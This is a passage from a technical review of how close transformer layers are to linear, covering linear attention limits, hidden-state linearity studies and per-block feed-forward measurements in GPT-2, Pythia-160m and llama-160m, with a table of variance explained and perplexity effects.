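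Linear attention has limits that a full transformer does not. *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners* (2024) proves that every layer's output in a linear-attention model is a linear function of the new input, with coefficients that can depend on the examples in a complicated way, so the model cannot represent a quadratic function of that input. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023) reports that linear attention can replace trained softmax layers in standard transformers, and that the replacement matches more closely as the input dimension grows, for every layer but the first. But those transformers were trained on linear tasks, for which linear attention is already a good solution.

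### How linear are the layers of language models?

Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, measured how well a single matrix can predict the hidden states after one layer from those before it. In language models such as GPT, LLaMA and OPT, the best matrix explained about 99% of the variation.

The skip connections are the main reason for caution. With them, each layer adds only a small change to the hidden state, so the state after the layer is nearly the state before it. Suppose a layer adds a vector one tenth as long as the hidden state, and no matrix can predict any of it. The matrix that copies the old state still explains 1/1.01 of the variation, which gives a score of 0.99. When Razzhigaev and colleagues subtracted the old state and scored only the change, linearity fell significantly. They also found rare tokens with very large errors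 in some layers, and suggest that these nonlinear cases may matter a great deal for the model's behaviour.

*How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?* (Whipp, 2026) avoided the problem by measuring each feed-forward block's own output, before the skip connection adds the block's input back. The study covers GPT-2, Pythia-160m and llama-160m, three small language models with twelve blocks each. A linear map explained more than 90% of the variance in seven of the 36 blocks and less than half in eleven. In GPT-2 it explained 99.6% for the third block and 22% for the ninth. *How to Dissect a Muppet* (2022) also found substantial nonlinearity in the language model BERT, with 30% to 60% of the variance unexplained.

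The activation function does not determine which blocks are nearly linear. GPT-2 and Pythia-160m have the same width, number of blocks and activation (GELU), but their second blocks differ greatly in how close they are to linear. Whipp replaced one block at a time with the best-fitting linear layer, which has about an eighth as many weights. The table gives the share of variance that the layer explains and the resulting rise in perplexity. Perplexity is the number of equally likely tokens that would give the same uncertainty as the model's predictions.

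| Model | Second block: variance explained | Second block: rise in perplexity | Eleventh block: variance explained | Eleventh block: rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 95% | 1.1 | 67% | 5.5 |
| Pythia-160m | 45% | 63 | 86% | 12 |
| llama-160m | 47% | 19 | 56% | 8.8 |

In each model, replacing the less linear of the two blocks harmed predictions more. Across models, the share of variance doesn't reliably predict this harm, although the models start from different perplexities, which complicates the comparison. Pythia's eleventh block is more linear than GPT-2's, but replacing it does more harm. A few hidden features with very large variance can dominate the share of variance, while a block's effect on predictions may depend on the other features.

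Large features also make it easy to underestimate linearity. Whipp trained a linear layer by gradient descent to imitate GPT-2's second block, and after 3,000 steps the layer explained only about 25% of the variance. The exact solution explains 95%, so earlier estimates that relied on trained linear layers may be too low.

Whipp also added a small set of simple feature products to the best linear map, to test whether they make up the nonlinear part. In most blocks, the products explained less than one additional percentage point of the variance, so a linear model with a few added products would not describe these blocks well either.

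People often argue informally that trained networks are almost linear inside. They mean that concepts correspond to directions in the hidden states, which can be added, subtracted and scaled, and they accept that the output is a nonlinear function of the input. This is a claim about representation, and it can be true even if the layers compute the concepts nonlinearly. For example, a ReLU network can compute XOR with several hidden units and then represent the answer along a single direction. Whipp's results are evidence against nearly linear computation in many blocks, but they do not test the claim about directions. Supporters also cite networks linearised in their parameters, which need not be close to linear in their inputs.

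On XOR and the context task, gated linear networks with suitable gates reproduce the shape of the loss curve of ReLU networks with one hidden layer. With two hidden layers the timing varies between runs, so it is safer to claim agreement only in direction. ReLU networks also reuse hidden units across contexts, which agrees in direction with the preference for shared paths. Linear attention reproduces the direction of Adam's advantage, on a task much simpler than language. Treating a trained feed-forward block as linear works for a few blocks and fails for many others, so one has to measure each block.
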